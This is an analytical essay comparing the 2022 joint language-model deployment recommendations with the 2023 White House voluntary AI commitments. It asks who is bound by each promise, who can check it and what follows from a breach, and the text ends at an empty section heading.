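# From the 2022 Joint Deployment Recommendations to the 2023 Voluntary AI Commitments

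## Hosted language models, and what makes a promise enforceable or verifiable

On June 2, 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which sold access to language models, jointly published a short list of recommended practices for any organization that deploys such models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and two university research centers publicly supported it. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the most capable models. These texts are companies' statements about how companies should or will behave, not legislation. Their worth depends a good deal on whether anyone can impose consequences on a company that breaks its word, and whether anyone outside the company can find out that it did.

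### How a provider serves a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, which is roughly how AI21 Labs defined it when it launched Jurassic-1 in August 2021. The model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with adjustable numbers. A training program adjusts those numbers until the network predicts an enormous quantity of text well. The final numbers are the model weights. The largest version of Jurassic-1 had 178 billion of them, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer.

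The three companies behind the joint recommendation kept their models' weights and sold access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's program sends text to the provider's computers, which run the model and return a continuation. OpenAI (2020) described its API at launch as "text in, text out". The provider can see which account sent each request and what it contained, and can refuse later ones.

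*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes between model weights as information, which people can copy, and as a tool, which people can use. Hosting lets customers use the tool, within limits the developer sets, without getting the information. A developer who releases the weights cannot take them back or release only the harmless part. Microsoft researchers tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies, by publishing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model, and the others could not use it.

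*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six of the many arrangements between keeping a model secret and giving it away. People who download a model can weaken or switch off its content filters, and the developer has trouble tracking what they do with it. Hosting a model avoids both problems only while its weights remain private. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service.

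### Who could police whom

From the start in 2020, OpenAI reviewed every application built on its models before launch, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and what the developer planned to do about misuse. It cut off access for uses such as harassment and spam. By the time it dropped its waiting list in November 2021, tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform, under rules that prohibited nine kinds of content, from malware to political campaigning (OpenAI, 2021). AI21 limited how much text its trial users could generate and manually reviewed every request for a custom model. Microsoft, which resold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, required applicants to show a well-defined use and could block abusive users, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service helps customers accelerate innovation with large AI models*.

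In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for disinformation campaigns, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. Like AI21, OpenAI had also limited the length of outputs, until a pilot project showed that the limit had little effect on violations. The company probably could not have learned any of this after giving the weights away. Outsiders could not tell how much misuse it missed, because "hundreds" is the company's own count, it comes with no total, and they did not have the usage records.

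No outsider had the same control over providers that providers had over their customers. No outside reviewer had to approve GPT-3 before it went on sale, and no outsider could directly withdraw it. Ordinary law still applied, so a customer could sue over a broken contract and a regulator could pursue deceptive advertising, but neither could monitor a provider the way the provider monitored its customers. Providers also set their own rules and could loosen them. By August 2024, AI21 Labs' *Responsible use* guidelines allowed developers to release applications to live users without additional approval, while AI21 kept the right to suspend their access at any time. AI21 could make this change, which may well have been sensible, without an outsider's consent.

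Hosting probably made the imbalance worse. According to Solaiman, more open releases make a model easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for the developer to control. A provider can therefore observe its customers well through an API, while outsiders can learn little about the provider. Shevlane conceded that structured access, his name for controlled arrangements of this sort, could centralize power in developers' hands. He suggested that governments could regulate access, much as they ban shops from selling alcohol to minors, and could require developers to let outside researchers examine their models. He did not think open release would solve the problem, because people who download a model are free to use it but have no say in how others use it.

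Two weeks before the joint recommendation, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues objected in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* to each developer setting its release policy alone. They proposed a board to review researchers' requests for access to models, but the developer would have a seat on the board and make the final decision.

### The companies in mid-2022

Cohere, AI21 Labs and OpenAI, which issued the joint recommendations, all earned revenue, or hoped to, from hosted models. *Why businesses are buzzing over transformers* (Vanian, 2022) reported that Cohere, a Toronto startup, had just raised $125 million to sell language tools to developers. AI21 Labs was a Tel Aviv startup. OpenAI, the best known of the three, had a $1 billion deal with Microsoft (*GPT-3 for All*, DeepLearning.AI). Google had published papers about its largest language models but had not released the models.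 Anthropic had about 40 people and $580 million in new funding, and its announcement of that funding describes research but no product. Meta, which would join the White House commitments a year later, favored open release.

Two of the three companies that endorsed the joint recommendation did business with the companies that wrote it. Microsoft resold OpenAI's models, and Google Cloud (2021) had announced that its chips would power Cohere's platform. In principle, a chip supplier has some leverage because it could withhold the chips. The announcement included no safety conditions, but a press release would not usually list them.

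### Recommendation, endorsement, commitment, duty

Companies can publicly state the same idea with very different force. "Providers should test their models" is a recommendation. "We welcome the advice that providers test their models" is an endorsement. "We will test our models" is a voluntary commitment. A legal duty would read more like "a developer shall test its models, and a court may fine one that does not."

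A recommendation binds nobody, including the companies that make it, though ignoring their own advice would embarrass them. In OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), which carries the joint recommendation, the three companies wrote "we're recommending" and said they hoped other providers would adopt the practices. Endorsers commit to even less. Microsoft welcomed "this and other efforts", which it could do without changing its own practices.

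A voluntary commitment at least comes from a named company, and critics can cite the company's own words against it. That the company made the promise voluntarily does not settle whether it can later abandon it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, a voluntary membership body whose rules oblige holders of patents that a technical standard depends on to license them on fair terms. A holder that refuses may face both a claim for breach of contract and an antitrust case. A voluntary promise can therefore be enforced in court if someone creates the legal means to do so.

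### Enforceability and verification

A promise is enforceable if someone has the authority to impose a consequence when the promisor breaks it. It is verifiable if someone other than the promisor has enough access to tell whether the promisor kept it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) follows arms control specialists in describing verification as whatever gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) assumes a sequence in which a party first declares what it is doing, someone verifies the declaration, and enforcement may follow.

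That sequence can fail at either step. The international ban on biological weapons binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001, according to CBW Events, which follows the treaty's meetings. Because the treaty had no inspectors to send, Russia took its 2022 accusation of biological weapons activity by the United States and Ukraine to a political body, the UN Security Council. The Council rejected the accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*.

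The use of chemical weapons in Syria is an example of the opposite failure, in which a violation is known but draws little response. Brundage and colleagues note that Bashar al-Assad used these weapons to murder civilians and that other countries imposed minimal consequences.

Company promises can also be hard to enforce or verify. Suppose a developer promises to publish a model card, a report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, with every release. Anyone can check online whether the card is there, but the developer need not face any consequence if it is missing. Checking the card's accuracy is much harder, because a reader would need to see the tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, distinguishes evidence from a model's behavior, evidence from documents, and evidence that requires access close to the weights. It argues that governments now call for safety claims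 that independent checkers cannot verify with the access they have.

Brundage and colleagues thought verification was very useful even when no penalty follows, though not enough by itself. Customers and journalists can react to a broken promise if they can see it. A developer that can confirm that its competitors are not cutting corners also has less reason to do so itself. A penalty without verification seems to me weaker than verification without a penalty, because it depends on a leak or an accident to reveal the breach.

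### Four questions for any promise

The same four questions apply to every text from the joint recommendation onward:

1. Who is bound?
2. To what exact act?
3. Who can check?
4. What follows from a breach?

Suppose a fictional company, Acme AI, promises, "We test our models before release." Almost every word is ambiguous. "We" presumably means Acme, but if another company resells the model, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's, a customer may not know which company tested it. "Test" could mean a short spelling check or red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harmful or unintended things to find its weaknesses. "Models" may or may not include a retrained version of an old one. GPT-3 went to selected customers in June 2020 and to any developer in a supported country in November 2021, and a company could honestly call either date the "release." Acme also does not say who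 can check the promise or what happens if Acme breaks it.

Brundage and colleagues list sample claims of this sort, such as a promise to act in line with society's interests, and complain that claims about AI development are often too vague for outsiders to assess. Bad faith is not the only reason. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that many of the risks of language models were still hard to measure, and a company will struggle to promise an exact result that it cannot measure. It can still promise an exact procedure. A version that answers all four questions might run like this:

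> Before Acme AI gives anyone outside the company, including resellers and private testers, access to a new or retrained model, ten people who did not build the model will spend two weeks trying to make it write working malware and fraudulent messages. Acme will publish the number and kind of successful attempts in a model card on the day access begins. An auditor chosen by Acme's customers may inspect the model, the test logs and the access records. If the auditor finds that Acme gave access without the test, Acme will refund each customer's last three months of fees. These terms are part of Acme's contract with every customer.

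The routine terms do the most to make the promise verifiable and enforceable. Access records let the auditor compare the date of the test with the date of the first outside user. Acme could forge its logs, so the auditor also needs the model itself, to repeat some of the attempts and see whether the results match. The final sentence turns a statement on a website into a promise that a customer can enforce in court. It does much less for a person who loses money to a fraudulent message that the model wrote, because that person has no contract with Acme. Protecting outsiders would take a law.

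Even under this version, Acme could run the full test, find that the model produces malware, publish the result and open access the same day without breaking its promise. The four questions show whether anyone can hold a company to its promise, but not whether the promise requires enough of the company. To require enough, this one would also have to state which test results stop a release.

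## The June 2022 joint recommendation and its endorsers

The joint recommendation by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs lists seven practices under three principles. It contains no definitions, deadlines or numbers. The companies called it preliminary and based it on their experience of selling models through an API. They hoped it would also help organizations that publish their models' weights or only use a model internally.

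OpenAI had described much of that experience on March 3, 2022, in its account of the hundreds of actors it had stopped. Besides disinformation, it had prepared for malware from Codex, its model for writing code, and it admitted that it had sometimes been slow to act against misuse for which it had no clear policy. After its pilot project on output length, it also came to think that short posts boosting misleading content could be a greater risk than the long fake articles it had worried about.

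OpenAI also found that the standard academic tests often missed the problems it saw in practice. Some measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others lumped everything together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about what a model will write when its answers are unrestricted, and many prompts did not resemble what customers typed. OpenAI built its own metrics and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as hate speech or self-harm). It said it was discussing these issues with other companies that deployed language models, probably including Cohere and AI21.

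### Prohibiting misuse

The joint recommendation starts with rules for customers. Providers should publish usage guidelines and terms of use that prohibit "material harm to individuals, communities, and society", for example through spam, fraud or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The guidelines should name the fields in which language models need extra scrutiny and prohibit unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics like race or religion.

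Anyone can check whether a provider has published such guidelines, but it is harder to judge whether they prohibit enough, because the companies did not define material harm, list the fields or say who decides a disputed case. Chris Potts, who teaches language technology at Stanford, gave an example of such a dispute in the June 13, 2022 episode of the CS224U Podcast. He imagined using a model to share what he thought was vital information about world events, while someone else called it astroturfing and wanted it shut down, and he asked who would settle the matter. His guest, Percy Liang, the director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), replied that social media companies had long struggled with the same problem. In practice the provider would decide, because it controls the account.

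Under the joint recommendation, providers should also build systems to enforce their guidelines. These systems "may include" rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer can send), content filters, approval of applications before launch, and monitoring for unusual activity. Because of the word "may", a provider with only a rate limit could say it follows the advice.

Within nine months, OpenAI dropped one of the four controls, its pre-launch review of applications. Developers had submitted a form, and OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a question or a refusal. *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* (2023) announced that OpenAI had removed the review because its automated monitoring had improved. A spokesperson told TechCrunch in March 2023 that the overwhelming majority of applications had passed. The review may have caught very little, or it may have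 discouraged people with bad plans from applying, and only OpenAI had the records to tell which. Either way, dropping the review was consistent with the joint recommendation.

Monitoring users reduces their privacy, a tradeoff the three companies did not mention. Liang pointed out that a provider that collects no data protects its users' privacy perfectly but cannot see what they are doing, so it has to log something to detect misuse. The joint recommendation gives no guidance on how much to log or for how long.

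A provider that followed both practices exactly would have more control over its customers, who would gain no new claim on the provider.

### Mitigating unintentional harm

Because models can do harm even when nobody misuses them, the companies advised providers to evaluate them comprehensively, minimize sources of bias in the training text, and reduce unsafe behavior with techniques such as learning from human feedback. In that technique, people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

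"Comprehensive" is hard to define, especially after OpenAI's complaints about the available tests, and the companies named no test and no result that should stop a launch. Their recommendations can also conflict, since OpenAI had noted in March that filtering harmful text out of the training data can introduce bias.

Providers had commercial reasons to do some of this work anyway. OpenAI had trained its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions, and developers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. But OpenAI did not expect safety and profit to always coincide. It wrote that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate, and that a company that waits gives up immediate profit. Providers most need a rule when waiting reduces their profit, but the joint recommendation has none about how long to wait.

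The companies also recommended documenting known weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code, along with safety advice for particular models and uses. They explained that in some cases no amount of prevention can completely eliminate unintended harm. VentureBeat, a technology news site, suggested that model cards might serve the purpose and noted that Google had used one for its PaLM model. Because providers would document only the weaknesses they know of, one that tests very little can honestly publish a short list.

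### Collaborating with stakeholders

Building diverse teams and seeking broad input is probably the vaguest of the seven practices. The companies argued that diverse perspectives are needed to understand how a model will behave in the real world, where it may reinforce biases or fail to work for some groups. They did not say whose input a provider should seek, or whether the provider has to respond to it. Liang hosted a public discussion with the three companies on Twitter Spaces, a live audio service, but they had time for only one audience question. He blamed this at least partly on the format.

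VentureBeat thought this principle might be the hardest to follow and cited Google, which had dismissed the former heads of its AI ethics team. Google supported the joint recommendation.

Under the joint recommendation, providers should also publicly disclose what they learn about safety and misuse. OpenAI's March account is a fairly good model for this because it includes mistakes. The company admitted, for instance, that it had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text from its training data less aggressively than it might have. It also said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. The joint recommendation, published three months later, does not mention statistics or set a schedule, so a provider could publish one blog post, then nothing for years, and still follow it.

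### Respect for labor, and the Sama contracts

The remaining practice is to treat all labor in the language model supply chain with respect. Developers rely on people to read and label text, some of it horrifying, so that a program can learn to recognize it. The companies recommended high standards for the working conditions of in-house reviewers and "well-specified standards" for outside vendors, such as ensuring that labelers can opt out of a given task. "Respect" is vague, but the opt-out may be the most concrete item in the document.

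The following January, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, described working conditions at Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that employed labelers in Kenya. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021. From that November, it sent tens of thousands of passages, many of them graphic descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, for about three dozen workers to label. On February 17, 2022, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would wind down the work, and Sama delivered the last batch in March. The joint recommendation came out on June 2, so OpenAI cannot have gone against it here. The case is still useful for testing whether the labor practice would have protected these workers if it had existed a year earlier.

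Perrigo reported that the labelers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of their work. All four workers he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed several points, saying that workers earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, that the workload was 70 passages a shift rather than the 150 to 250 workers had reported, and that therapists were available at any time. OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health, and that OpenAI had understood that workers could opt out of any task "without penalization".

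So OpenAI believed it already had the safeguard it later recommended to others. Perrigo does not report whether the workers could really refuse a task, but his figures suggest that refusing might have been expensive. The most junior labelers, who made up most of the group, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. When the contracts ended, most of the workers moved to tasks without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. If opting out also meant losing the bonus, it would have cost a junior labeler almost 30 percent of their $240 monthly pay. The joint recommendation does not settle whether a worker in that position can "opt out".

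Clearer instructions might have prevented another problem. In February 2022 Sama collected 1,400 sample images for OpenAI, and a billing document placed some of them in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said it canceled all its work for OpenAI because OpenAI had added illegal categories after the image collection began. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Workers said managers had told them the cancellation was because of an earlier TIME story about Sama's work for Facebook.

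OpenAI's reply describes an understanding, which is weaker than a check. Following the labor practice would have meant holding Sama to a standard, but it would not have let anyone else see whether OpenAI did so. OpenAI did not disclose which firms labeled its data. The public learned of the conditions because a reporter obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four workers, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. A footnote in OpenAI's March 2022 account, published two weeks after the message from Sama's chief executive, describes the mental health of people who label toxic data as an industry-wide challenge. It does not mention Sama or the canceled contracts.

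### Five statements of support

Below the joint recommendation, OpenAI's website includes statements from five supporters: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CRFM and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. All five praise the document, but none promises to follow any part of it.

Anthropic gave the bluntest warning, that language models have "significant inherent safety issues", and called the practices an important step toward minimizing harm. It was developing language models itself but did not add that it would adopt the practices.

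Google's statement is the narrowest. It affirms the importance of analyzing models and training data to reduce harm, bias and misrepresentation, and it mentions documentation. This covers the practices on unintentional harm reasonably well but omits enforcement against misuse, disclosure of lessons and labor. Google then praised a thoughtful step by "these AI providers", wording that seems to exclude Google even though it is an AI provider itself.

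Microsoft came closest to accepting an obligation when it wrote that "we must continue to collaborate as an industry" and share best practices, but sharing practices would not commit it to adopting them. Microsoft had also invested in OpenAI, with about half of the investment in credits for its Azure cloud, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere partners with Google Cloud to train large language models* (2021).

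The two research centers sold no language models, so most of the practices did not apply to them. John Bansemer, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, called the principles an important contribution to a global conversation. On its website, CSET wrote only that it "shows support" for the statement.

Liang, writing for CRFM, commended the companies for a first step, but his is the only one of the five statements that criticizes the document. He described the principles as high-level and written from the perspective of model developers. He wanted more voices from academia, industry and civil society, and said the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result. Liang already had some connection to OpenAI, which had thanked him for feedback on its March account. Potts asked him on the podcast how independent academics can be when AI companies hire their students and fund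 some of their research. Liang called it a tough question and said it was on his mind.

It is unclear when Microsoft joined, though the date matters little because Microsoft promised nothing. VentureBeat's article, written the day after the release, lists the other four supporters but not Microsoft. Radical Ventures, an investor in Cohere, listed Microsoft first in its newsletter that same week. The newsletter mentions VentureBeat's coverage, so it came later. Microsoft may have added its name after the first day, or VentureBeat may have missed it. The copies on OpenAI's and AI21 Labs' websites both include Microsoft's statement but do not show when it was posted, and the OpenAI PDF of June 2 omits all the endorsements.

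### Early criticism and the case for a modest start

VentureBeat welcomed the initiative as a possible first step toward industry-wide practices, but called the recommendations rather abstract and saw "no real way of enforcing them", even against companies that signed up. If anything, this understated the problem, because there was nothing for companies to sign up to. VentureBeat also suggested that the companies might be aligning themselves early with the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which it expected to have worldwide effects around 2025. This is plausible, but VentureBeat offered no evidence about the companies' motives.

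On the podcast, Liang called the document well-intentioned, short on details and "an opening move", and said that not much had happened since. He wanted two additions, either of which would have given outsiders a specific action to check for. One was a deployment threshold, which would bar companies from deploying a model unless it passed certain safety standards, as is normal in other industries. The other was a set of targets with dates, like the pledges countries make on carbon emissions.

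Potts was more concerned about what happens after a failure. He applauded the companies' effort, but said "guidelines are unenforceable" and that contracts would decide the important questions. A customer might buy access to a model that then sends spam or writes something hateful the customer never intended. The provider can say the model passed every required test, so the customer must have misused it. The customer can answer that the tests were inadequate and the product was faulty. Potts suggested working on norms for what these contracts may contain.

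His criticism fits the joint recommendation well. It recommends that providers publish terms of use, which customers have to accept, but does not specify any obligations those terms should place on the provider.

Liang agreed that contracts mattered but thought they would be hard to make specific enough to verify. Customers can give a language model tasks that nobody has ever tried, so no contract can list them all. He favored something like a nutrition label showing results from many tests, but admitted that companies would work on the tests listed and neglect other risks. On June 24, Potts (2022) reported in *Percy Liang on CRFM's first and next 30 years* that both men saw the document as a step in the right direction. The document left open who would decide what counts as misuse, who would answer for harm and what kind of law would develop.

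In their post of May 17, 2022, Liang and colleagues at CRFM had already proposed a different approach, which was to create a procedure first and let the norms emerge from individual decisions. A developer would invite outside researchers to apply for access to a model, and each applicant would submit two or three pages on the project's aims, the access it needed and its possible harms. At least three members of the review board would assess the proposal, and the board would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it. The developer would make the final decision, but the wider community could see when it departed from the board's advice.

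The joint recommendation offers less visibility than that. A developer that ignored the board might damage its reputation, whereas a provider that quietly ignores the seven practices may not. But the board proposal was narrower. It covered researchers' access and explicitly left out deployment to users, which was the business of all three companies. It could have helped outsiders find faults in a model, but the board would have had no say over whether a company sold it.

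There is a decent case for the companies' modest start. Exact rules written in 2020, when OpenAI opened its API, might well have limited output length, which OpenAI later found did little. Requiring a certain score on the benchmarks of 2022 could have been worse, because companies would have trained their models for tests that did not reflect real misuse. Potts saw some advantage in companies setting guidelines while they were still small. Critics could also quote the joint recommendation when a provider had no usage policy or hid its models' weaknesses. Even Liang and colleagues favored "starting small" with their board, though they also wanted to stay concrete.

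This justifies the lack of safety thresholds much better than it justifies the other omissions. A company does not need a good measure of harm to publish a yearly count of the accounts it has cut off, name the firms that label its data, or set a date for the next version of its advice. The three companies could have recommended all of this in June 2022, and outsiders could have checked most of it.

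### The promised updates

The three companies made one promise about their own conduct, which was that they "will update these principles and practices" with the broader community over time. They expected the recommendations to change significantly. In *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022), the trade publication Slator interpreted this as a promise of continual updates.

No update seems to have appeared. In August 2026 OpenAI's page still had its original date and showed no revision. Cohere's page is also dated June 2, 2022, and AI21's copy shows no changes. Later papers cite the original, including *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., May 2023) and *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) gives the date as July 2022, which might suggest a second version, but it links to the June 2 PDF.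 The companies could have revised the text privately, but that would hardly count as updating it with the broader community.

These citations show that the document helped advance public discussion, one of its stated aims, but they are not evidence that any provider changed its behavior.

The companies never said when they would update the text, and it went out of date. It still listed application approval as a suggested control after OpenAI had abandoned the practice. Some of the shared work may have moved to the Partnership on AI, a coalition that included OpenAI. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites an April 2023 announcement that the coalition was developing shared safety protocols for large models. Cohere later made the White House commitments, but AI21 Labs did not.

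## The July 2023 White House commitments

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after the joint recommendation, and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Governments began to take a close interest. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress the companies' responsibility to make safe products. The White House hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. The administration also consulted 20 other governments about the commitments, according to its fact sheet of July 21, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

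It is not publicly known who drafted the text. The White House wrote that it had "secured" the commitments, while OpenAI described a process "coordinated by the White House". The Associated Press called the administration a broker in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023). Deccan Herald's *White House says 8 more companies have pledged to make AI safe*, published that September, called the whole effort industry-led. None of these accounts names an author or describes what either side conceded.

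On July 21 Biden announced the commitments with executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI never publicly joined, and FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* could not establish whether the White House had asked it to.

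### The eight commitments

The full text of the July commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, lists two under safety, two under security and four under trust.

The first safety commitment is to red-team models, using both staff and outsiders. Each company commits to developing a detailed testing regime, with help from independent experts, for every major public release of a model within the text's scope. Testers should pay particular attention to five subjects:

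- whether the model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop
- whether it helps people find or exploit software flaws
- what it can do when connected to other tools, including physical systems
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The second commitment is to work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about risks and attempts to get around safeguards. It requires each company to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards, as the founders of the Frontier Model Forum soon did.

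Under security, the companies commit to protecting unreleased model weights. Only people whose jobs require access should have it, and each company should have a program for detecting threats from insiders. The companies also commit to rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, through contests, prizes or bounties.

The first trust commitment is to help people recognize AI-generated audio and images. A company can embed a watermark, attach data about where the content came from, or both. It should also provide a tool for checking whether its own system made a particular piece of content. The second is to publish a report on each significant new model within scope, including its safety evaluations, important limitations and adversarial testing results. The last two are to prioritize research on societal risks, such as bias and threats to privacy, and to develop AI that helps with problems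 like climate change and the early detection of cancer.

### Acts and aims

Some of these commitments call for specific actions. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report, runs a bounty program, offers a tool for checking images or belongs to a forum. The commitments on model weights also call for specific actions, but outsiders cannot see who has access to a company's files.

Other commitments name only an aim. The companies commit "generally" to empowering their safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, but specify no budget, staffing level or project. A company with one researcher studying bias could claim to have kept that promise. The commitment to tackle society's greatest challenges restrains companies even less, because they already wanted to sell AI to hospitals and energy firms.

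Even the acts the companies promised are loosely defined. The fact sheet describes testing AI systems "before their release", but the red-teaming commitment in the full text does not specify when the tests must take place or what should happen if a model does badly. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that a company need not brief its senior leaders on the results before they decide to release a model. Acme AI's promise had the same gap.

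The watermarking commitment covers only systems introduced after a company has developed its watermarking system, and it has no deadline for developing one. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories about their progress. In January 2025, eighteen months after making the commitment, Inflection replied that it had no formal watermarking system and was still evaluating methods.

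The commitment on model weights covers theft and leaks but does not restrict a company that publishes its weights on purpose. According to the fact sheet, companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called this a "gaping hole". His remark appears in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023), a set of comments by the center's researchers. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model that week, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Meta could make all eight commitments without changing its policy of publishing weights.

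The fact sheet also refers to telling users when "content" is AI-generated, whereas the full text covers only audio and images. Caleb Withers, a colleague of Scharre's, thought leaving out text was a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems mainly produced text, though he added that people can generally defeat watermarks by editing the content.

Google and Inflection, two of the original seven signatories, used differently worded versions of the commitments in their replies to the Brennan Center. Google organized its answers by the headings of the full text, while Inflection copied the fact sheet's summaries and answered those.

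### Which models count

The July text includes a scope clause before the list of commitments. Under this clause, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. GPT-4 and any later model that only equals it are therefore exempt from those commitments. Tim Fist, one of Scharre's colleagues, noted that the commitments also seem to exclude narrower systems without GPT-4's breadth.

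There is a reasonable case for exempting models already on the market, since companies could no longer test them before launch. Exempting a new model because it is only as capable as GPT-4 is harder to justify, since people could misuse it in the same ways.

The clause is short but important because it limits five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, protecting weights, rewarding reports of weaknesses, marking content and publishing reports. These five include most of the specific actions. The clause does not limit the other three, which cover sharing information, researching societal risks and addressing great challenges. Of these three, only the first includes an action that outsiders can easily check.

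The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the scope clause to cover generative models that are overall more powerful than the same company's most advanced model. Most of the eight newcomers were not competing to build the world's most powerful model, so the July clause might have exempted nearly everything they made. That may be why the clause changed, though the White House did not explain the revision.

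Suppose a single score could measure a model's overall power. (Neither text provides such a measure, which is a problem.) GPT-4 scores 80, and the best model from Birch AI, a fictional mid-sized company, scores 50. Birch's next model scores 60. The July text does not require Birch to red-team the new model or publish a report on it, because the model is weaker than GPT-4. The September text requires both, because the model is more powerful than Birch's previous best.

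For later releases, "current" in the July text could mean July 2023 or the day a new model comes out. Assuming the September clause refers to Birch's best model at the time of each release, the table shows what happens if Birch catches up with GPT-4 two years later, when the best model in the industry scores 95.

| Birch's release | July text, frontier fixed at July 2023 | July text, frontier moves | September text |
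|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: next model, scoring 60 | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| 2023: cheaper model, scoring 45 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 2025: new best model, scoring 85 | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| 2025: cheaper version, scoring 82 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

If the frontier moves, the July text covers only models that set a new industry-wide record. If it stays fixed, the text covers more models every year, eventually including cheap ones. The September text is stricter for a company that is behind, but it lets any company release a slightly weaker version of its best model without new tests. This is a weakness because a cheaper model can reach many more users.

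The September text also adds several qualifications. Companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles in developing AI, which is sensible for a group that included a chipmaker (Nvidia) and a data-labeling firm (Scale AI). Red-teaming must be consistent with privacy law and the company's contracts, and testers need to consider the five subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The contract qualification could matter a good deal, since a company writes many of its own contracts and outsiders usually cannot read them.

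Neither text specifies whether the September version replaced the July one for the first seven companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) announces Apple's signing but does not specify which version Apple accepted. Anyone checking a company's conduct would first have to work out which scope clause applied to that company.

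### A first step toward law

The White House's introduction to the July document describes the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and adds that managing the risks of AI will require new laws, oversight and enforcement. This passage stated the administration's plans but did not oblige the companies to support any particular bill.

In both the July list of commitments and the September text, the companies "intend" their commitments to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. This is weaker than a promise, but the wording makes it hard for a company to argue that the commitments were only for 2023 or only for Biden's presidency.

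It is less clear what would end the commitments. The sentence does not specify whether the regulations must be American or federal, how much they must overlap with the commitments, or who decides. A law that required safety reports but not watermarks might or might not count. According to the White House, Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on the commitments. The administration evidently did not think the order had replaced them, because it added Apple as a signatory nine months later.

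Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, found the sentence understandable but warned that American legislation might take a long time. They wanted companies to set themselves stricter standards than any law they expected, instead of waiting for a law to pass.

### Speed and accountability

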